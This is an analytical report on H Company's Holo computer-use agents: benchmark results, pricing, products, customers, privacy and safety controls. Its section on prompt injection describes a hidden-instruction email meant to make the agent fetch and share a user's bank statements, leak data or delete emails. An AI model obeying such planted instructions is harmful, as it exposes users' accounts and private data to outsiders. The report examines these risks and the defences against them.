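The 80.4% comes from two runs with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so the two runs were roughly 3 to 4.5 points apart. H Company's *Holo3 35B A3B* had reported 77.8% for the same model. The difference could easily be luck, and so could the gap of about one point (about four tasks) between 77.8% and the larger model's 78.85%. H may have chosen 80.4% for its advertisement because it is higher, but that figure is also better documented. Verification by Xie and colleagues is the closest thing to an independent test of a Holo model. They run the developer's agent themselves or, for institutions they trust, examine the developer's records of the runs.

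All of these scores are above the human baseline of 72.36%, but that baseline comes from students who were new to the programs and worked on the original, unrepaired tasks.

Going by the dates in the workbook, Holo3 led the whole table for about a month, until an agent that uses Claude Opus 4.7 and can run code scored 83.6% on 21 May. Among models that work through the screen alone, it led until 9 July, when Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 80.7%. In August the leading models in that group were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 at 83.4%, and the best agent of any kind reached 90.2%. Still, it is impressive that Holo3-35B-A3B, with 3 billion active parameters, was ahead of much more general models such as Alibaba's own Qwen 3.7 Plus, which scored 73.3%.

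H's argument for Holo3 is mostly about price. In its chart, the larger model costs about $3 per million output tokens and the smaller one about $1.80, well below the large proprietary models. But the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses, which varies between models, and on the price of input, which may be the larger part of the bill. Holo1 used about 1,280 tokens to read a screenshot. If Holo3 uses the same number and rereads the last three screenshots at each step, a 30-step task involves about 111,000 tokens of images. At the $0.40 per million input tokens that H charges for the larger Holo3, those images cost about 4.5 cents, compared with 1.8 cents for output if the model writes 200 tokens per step.

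### Running Holo3.1 on a local machine

H tried to make its models work in more settings with Holo3.1. The 35B-A3B model scored 79.3% on AndroidWorld, the phone benchmark, up from 67% for Holo3. H also added smaller models and, for the first time, versions with compressed weights.

Developers normally store each model parameter as a 16-bit number. At that precision, 35 billion parameters take up about 70 gigabytes, more memory than most personal computers have. Compression, or quantization, rounds the parameters to fewer bits. At eight bits they take up about 35 gigabytes, and at four bits a little over 17, plus some overhead. The model uses only 3 billion parameters for each token, but all 35 billion have to fit in memory because different tokens use different ones. H Company says a compressed version can run on a Mac with an M3 chip or newer and 36 gigabytes of memory.

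H found that rounding lowered the model's OSWorld score by about two points, both in the 8-bit version and in the version using NVFP4, a 4-bit format from NVIDIA. On the DGX Spark, NVIDIA's small desktop computer for AI, the NVFP4 version processed 1.74 times as many tokens per second as the 16-bit version and 1.41 times as many as the 8-bit one. The NVFP4 version and improvements to the agent software together cut the average time per step from 6.8 seconds to 3.3.

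The main attraction of running a Holo model locally is probably privacy. Screenshots of an office computer can show salaries, medical records or customers' addresses, and a business that runs the model on its own machines doesn't have to send them to H. The agent still exchanges data with any website it visits.

### Holo4 adds code and tools

Theillard (2026) announced Holo4, H's newest models, on 28 September 2026. The models no longer rely on the screen alone. They can click and type, write and run code, or call other software directly, often within the same task. To add up 400 invoices, an agent can run a short program instead of opening each invoice and reading the total from a picture. It can still use the screen when there is no other way to operate a program.

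*StateAct* describes an agent that works with a program's internal state before it looks at the pixels, whereas Surfer-H read only screenshots. With the same 31-billion-parameter model, the new agent software raised the score on OSWorld-Verified from 66.9% to 81.1%, a gain larger than most of the differences between models on the leaderboard. Scores are therefore hard to compare unless they come from similar agent software.

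H Company's *Models API*, its page of models and prices, gives these figures:

| Model | OSWorld | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holo4 27B | 85.2% | $0.40 | $3.00 |
| Holo4 35B-A3B | 80.8% | $0.30 | $2.00 |

The 27B model costs more than the 35B-A3B model, despite having fewer parameters in total, because it uses all of them for every token, nine times as many as the 35B-A3B model uses. It costs the same as the larger Holo3 and scores about six points more. The 35B-A3B model scores only 0.4 points above the verified result of the Holo3 model of the same size. The price page doesn't specify whether Holo4 could run code in these tests. If it could, its scores should be compared with those of other agents that can run code, for which the record in August was 90.2%.

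OSWorld may be a poor test of Holo4's improvement. Holo4 accepts 256,000 tokens of context, four times as many as Holo3.1 on H's service, and it can run code. Both abilities should help most in tasks much longer than OSWorld's.

### OSWorld 2.0

The OSWorld team released a harder benchmark, OSWorld 2.0, in June 2026. It has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Many resemble the work H wants to automate, such as submitting an expense claim or filling in a visa application. The tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints each. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints an agent passes, weighted by importance, while the strict score counts only tasks in which it passes all of them. At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best strict score, 20.6%, according to Steel.dev's *OSWorld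 2.0*.

Scores have risen quickly since. Steel.dev lists 77.9% partial and 41.7% strict for Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for that run. An agent from Simular, a company that helped create the benchmark, reached 73.0% partial and 28.25% strict at $15.70 per task. The strict score is usually more relevant for a business, because even one wrong amount in an expense claim has to be found and corrected by someone.

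H's price page gives no OSWorld 2.0 score for Holo4, and the model's results on the older OSWorld-Verified benchmark are little help in predicting one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.7 Plus have similar scores on that benchmark, 72.1% and 73.3%, but Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* gives Sonnet a partial score of 35.8% and Qwen only 16.6%. Holo4 could resemble either model. Holo3 was trained on business tasks with several steps, which is a reason to expect a better result than Qwen's, but H's own announcement claimed a lead only on tasks within one application.

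## The products, the customers and the controls on the agents

Most of H's products are finished agents, though it also sells access to the Holo models on their own. It has changed its product range often. *H API Documentation* now lists three products: the Agents API, which runs agents for customers; the Models API, which gives programmers the models alone; and HoloTab, a Chrome extension. (An API lets one program use another.) H has dropped the names Runner H, Surfer H and Tester H.

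| Product | What the user supplies | What the agent does | Where it works | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner H (November 2024) | A written request | Splits the work among smaller agents and connected apps | H's platform | No longer listed |
| Surfer H (June 2025) | A task for the web | Browses and acts on websites | A web browser | Name gone; similar agents in the Agents API |
| Tester H (June 2025) | Software to test | Runs tests automatically | The customer's software | Name gone; testing is a use of the Agents API |
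| HoloTab (by April 2026) | A typed, spoken or recorded task | Acts on websites, once or on a schedule | The user's own Chrome | Offered free |
| HoloDesktop (2026) | A typed task | Operates any program on the screen | The user's own computer | Offered, as part of H's command-line tool |
| Computer-use Agents (July 2026) | A task, its context and a place to work | Operates browsers and desktops | H's cloud or the user's machine | Offered as the Agents API |

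### From Runner H to managed agents

In its first public demonstration, Runner H searched Apple's website for the slogan of the latest Apple watch. Kantor told Berthelot that he expected companies to use it to test websites and find new hires. By June 2025, Runner H had become a coordinator. According to FirstMark's *Powering the Agentic AI Era* (2025), a user gave it a single prompt and it delegated parts of the work to Surfer H and connected apps. H Company gave the public access "in waves" and aimed Tester H at businesses.

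HoloTab doesn't require an account. It works in the user's browser, where they are already logged in to various sites, while the model runs on H's servers. Users can also record a chore once and have HoloTab repeat it. The AI learns the steps from the video of the user's browsing, according to Journal du Net's *HoloTab* (2026).

HoloDesktop does the same kind of work across a whole computer, and other AI agents can call on it. H Company's *HoloDesktop CLI* suggests, for example, that a coding agent that has just fixed a bug could use HoloDesktop to click through the program and confirm the fix. H is also testing HoloWork, a desktop application that can read and act in connected accounts such as Gmail, according to the October version of H Company's *Privacy Policy* (2026).

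With H Company's Computer-use Agents of July 2026, customers no longer have to run anything themselves. In one of the company's examples, a user asks for the cheapest direct flight from Paris to Tokyo on Saturday and gets back the airline and the price. In a more ambitious example, one agent shortlists flats on Craigslist and a second negotiates with the landlord over WhatsApp. Another tests a website using agents that H has given blurred vision or a shaky pointer, to find where disabled visitors would give up.

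### Engineers inside client companies

For large companies, Cloix borrowed a method from Palantir, his previous employer, whose "forward-deployed" engineers build software on the customer's premises. Cloix told a Paris conference in July 2025 that H would serve two or three large customers that year and adjust the model to their work before selling more widely, Jones reported. He expected these customers to be European companies and said that LVMH, Amazon and Samsung had shown interest, but he did not mention contracts. Each of the three companies, or one of its owners, had invested in H.

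H Company's *Expert agents deployed on your infrastructure in weeks* describes how such a project runs now. H's engineers study a workflow, build a working agent on the customer's real systems, agree on the scope and the measures of success, and stay while the agent goes into use. This approach suits the technology because, as H had learned from Holo3, success in one setting may not carry over to the next. An engineer on site can notice, for example, that the agent keeps misreading an old invoicing program, and write instructions to help the agent use it.

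It is also slow to expand, because every large customer needs people, and Cloix said at the conference that the right ones are very hard to find. Euronews (2025) reported that H had about 70 employees in June 2025. Simplify now lists 201 to 500, which would mean that H's workforce has at least nearly tripled. The Agents API comes without engineers, so H can sell it to companies even when it has no engineers to send them.

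AWS Marketplace's *H Platform*, a listing in Amazon's software shop, prices the version with engineers at $100,000 a year, although each customer negotiates the final figure. H's claims about savings vary. The listing advertises running costs "up to 100x cheaper than traditional models", while H Company's *Operational agents that get the job done* puts the saving at 40% per run compared with a general-purpose model.

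### Who uses the agents

H describes its clients mostly by industry. It reports that an energy company cut the time to issue an invoice by 90%, that a bank cut the time to check new customers' identities by 50 to 70%, and that agents at an energy company handle more than 80% of invoices without manual work. H doesn't give the starting times, the number of cases or the error rates. People may still handle up to a fifth of the invoices in the last example, probably the difficult ones.

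Two of H's clients are named, but only by sources other than the clients themselves. H Company's *From email to quote in minutes not hours*, a sales page for insurers, reports that the charity Handicap International used H to monitor 13,000 sources of funding. This use is plausible, since missing a page does little harm and a person can check any promising grant. Wikipedia's article on H names the French lottery operator FDJ United as a client, but a search found no statement from FDJ United.

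User reviews are closer to first-hand evidence. AWS Marketplace shows an average of 4.4 out of 5 from 20 ratings on the review site G2. A salesperson in advertising technology wrote that the agent saves hours of research on brands' websites. But the salesperson also said that results differ between runs and some tasks stop partway, so the output still needs checking. A software tester found the agent promising and called human review "essential" for critical transactions. These reviewers seem to be individual users, not the large companies that Cloix wants as customers. The five reviews shown all date from 20 or 21 October 2026, so someone may have asked for them.

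H's partners have confirmed more than its customers have, but only that they distribute its models. Amazon's *H Company launches Holo-1 vision language models for UI understanding* announced that AWS customers could get Holo1 through the marketplace, and the chief executive of the French cloud company Scaleway praised the arrival of Holo2 on its systems. Both companies have a stake in H's success because Amazon is an investor and Scaleway belongs to iliad, the telecoms group of Xavier Niel, who is also an investor.

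### Approval, permissions and the stop button

Cloix told Boero that the agent stops before it places an order. In H Company's HoloTab product, purchases need confirmation, and the user has to complete the payment by hand. The user confirms every action in "Supervised" mode. "Balanced" is the default, and "Autonomous" leaves the agent mostly alone. H Company's *Guidelines for safe HoloTab use* strongly advises against the autonomous mode unless the user sets up a separate browser profile.

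This should prevent most unwanted purchases. It is less effective against errors that don't look like a purchase, such as an email to the wrong person or a wrong figure saved in a customer's record. Confirming every action would catch more of them, but a 30-step task could then require up to 30 confirmations, and people who click "yes" that often tend to stop reading the prompts. A scheduled routine may run with nobody watching.

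Some of these controls are instructions to the model, which it can fail to follow. H tells the agent to refuse to act on banking, healthcare, recruitment and gambling sites, among others, but acknowledges that the agent may not recognise such a site. These refusals can't apply to all of H's agents, because H advertises its work for a bank, and FDJ United, if it is a client, runs lotteries and betting. When a coding agent calls on the desktop agent, H's software instructs the coding agent to check with the user before anything is sent, deleted or paid for. H warns in *Holo Desktop CLI* that this "is not a safety boundary", because the coding agent still decides.

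Permissions are stronger because the customer's own systems enforce them. H's enterprise agents log in with an ordinary staff account and have only the rights the customer gives them. If the account can read orders but not issue refunds, the agent can't issue one, even if it misunderstands the task. But an agent with the right to issue refunds can still refund the wrong person. The Agents API also keeps passwords in a vault and lets the agent sign in without exposing them to the model. This makes a password harder to steal, but once logged in, the agent can do whatever the account allows.

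When the agent runs on a user's own computer, pressing Escape twice stops it, though this shortcut doesn't work on every Linux system. By default, a run also ends after 150 steps or 30 minutes. Stopping a run doesn't undo what the agent has already done. On a Mac, code that the agent writes runs in a sandbox, where it can make changes in only one folder and can't see the user's credentials. On Windows and Linux, the user has to install the sandbox first; without it, the code runs with all the user's permissions.

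### Logs, screenshots and where the data goes

H logs and timestamps each action so that a customer can replay a run and read the agent's reasoning. If an invoice goes out with the wrong total, the replay should show whether the agent misread the screen or typed the number into the wrong box. But somebody has to notice the error first, and the invoice's recipient may have paid by then. The model also generates the reasoning text, which may not reflect what actually caused the agent's actions.

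Replaying a run requires H or the customer to keep records of it, which reduces privacy. H offers enterprise customers both full replay and a "zero retention mode", but doesn't explain how much of a run they can replay in that mode. It also promises not to train on their data, and says its software will redact sensitive fields in screenshots before the images leave the customer's company, though the software can redact only the fields it recognises.

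Ordinary users get weaker privacy protections, which H Company reduced further during 2026. In the April version of its privacy policy, it promised to delete screenshots within an hour and prompts within 30 days, and did not list training models among its four purposes for using data. By October, H was keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days for users in the European Economic Area and 90 days for others, and could train on them unless the user objected. The October policy's terms on screenshots are also hard to reconcile, because H counts screenshots among these stored inputs but elsewhere promises to process them only briefly.

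During the HoloWork test, H collects screenshots and the contents of the apps and accounts that the agent opens, and keeps them until a year after the test ends. It trains models on this data, except for data from services that forbid it, such as Gmail. Users who object have to leave the test, and H doesn't remove what a model has already learned. By contrast, H stores no prompts or responses from the Models API by default.

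A user who wants to keep everything private needs to run both the model and the agent program locally. H Company's *Holo Desktop* states that no screenshots or keystrokes then leave the machine. H's "local" option runs only the program on the user's machine, and the program still sends its requests to H's model unless the user sets up another. Running both locally does not prevent the agent from clicking the wrong thing.

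H's website also advertises "H Company on the AWS European Sovereign Cloud", but searches found no announcement explaining which products run there. Amazon built this cloud for customers who want their data under European control. Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* describes a separate German parent company with its own subsidiaries, and technical barriers that prevent even Amazon's staff from accessing customers' data. According to Techzine's *Is the AWS European Sovereign Cloud sovereign enough*, the German parent is not a direct subsidiary of the American company. Amazon still owns it indirectly, so a customer worried about American court orders would want legal advice before relying on the cloud.

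### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in a web page, email or document, hoping an AI system will follow them. This can work because the model receives the user's request and the page's contents in the same input, and has no fully reliable way to tell which instructions it should follow. H's example is an ordinary-looking email containing invisible instructions for the agent to fetch the user's bank statements and share them in a document.

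An agent that reads only screenshots, as Surfer-H did, would not see invisible text, although it could still be misled by tiny or pale lettering. HoloTab can also run code on a page to read its contents, so it could pick up hidden text that a screenshot would not show. That code can also reach the user's login sessions, so a successful attack could let an outsider act in the user's accounts.

H's own tests found that attackers might be able to make the agent leak sensitive information or delete important emails. The defences H lists are training the model to refuse malicious instructions, telling the agent to avoid risky sites, and asking the user before taking sensitive actions. H reports that Holo3 Pro resists attacks "significantly" better than its earlier models, but gives no success rate, number of attacks or description of the test.

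Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* reports that fewer than 0.08% of attacks on its competing browser agent succeeded in an internal test with Claude Opus 4.8. The test combined known techniques, so a new kind of attack could succeed more often. Buyers can still compare the figure with the next version's, while H's customers have no similar figure.

H also advises against using HoloTab on sites that contain other people's personal information, or on work accounts with sensitive company data. But almost any inbox contains others' personal information, and the first task H suggests on its home page is to "Digest and draft Gmail replies".

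### The published safety evidence

The safety figures in the Holo1 paper come from a toxicity test that Andreux and colleagues ran on the finished models using ToxiGen, a dataset built around hateful statements about minority groups. This is a reasonable check on a chatbot because it measures what a model writes. But the main danger from a computer-use agent is a harmful action, such as deleting a year of invoices, which it could take without writing anything offensive.

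OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, a safety report on an earlier rival agent, covers risks closer to H's business: prompt injection, mistakes that are hard to reverse, and users who ask for something harmful. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OS-Harm* is a collection of recorded runs by computer-use agents, assessed separately for safety and for whether the agent completed the task. The separation is important because an agent can finish a task by unsafe means, which OSWorld's success scores wouldn't necessarily show.

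H's security certificates, SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001, cover how it protects its systems and data, so they don't fill this gap. A company could hold both and still have an agent that emails the wrong customer. Anyone who downloads a Holo model's open weights gets whatever caution H trained into the model, but not HoloTab's confirmations and site rules, and has to build their own.

### European sovereignty and Chinese base models

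H tells European companies that their data never passes through another company's models and that it "owns the entire inference chain", meaning everything needed to run the model. It also tells insurers that Holo3 is a proprietary model "trained exclusively on enterprise environments". That description is misleading because H built Holo3 from Alibaba's Qwen3.5, and most of Holo3's ability to process language and images comes from Qwen3.5's earlier training in China.

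The claim about data can still be true. H has downloaded and changed Qwen's weights, and running them sends nothing to Alibaba. A customer can put an open Holo model on its own servers, disconnect them from the internet and keep using it whatever Alibaba, H or any government decides. Few American rivals with closed models can offer that. For a hospital or a ministry, this independence is probably worth more than a model trained from scratch in Paris that runs only in someone else's cloud.

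This argument is weaker for customers who don't host the model themselves. H gives enterprises shared hosting by default, with separate encryption keys for each customer, and considers on-premise installation case by case. It sends data for users outside the European Economic Area to servers in the United States.

Local hosting also doesn't reveal what Alibaba put into the model. H can test a Qwen model for bias or hidden behaviour, but without the original training data it can't rule them out, and further training may not remove them. If Alibaba stopped releasing strong open models, H's customers could keep using their current models, but H would need another base for its next generation. Its Holotron models, which are apparently built on NVIDIA's, give it an alternative, though an American one.
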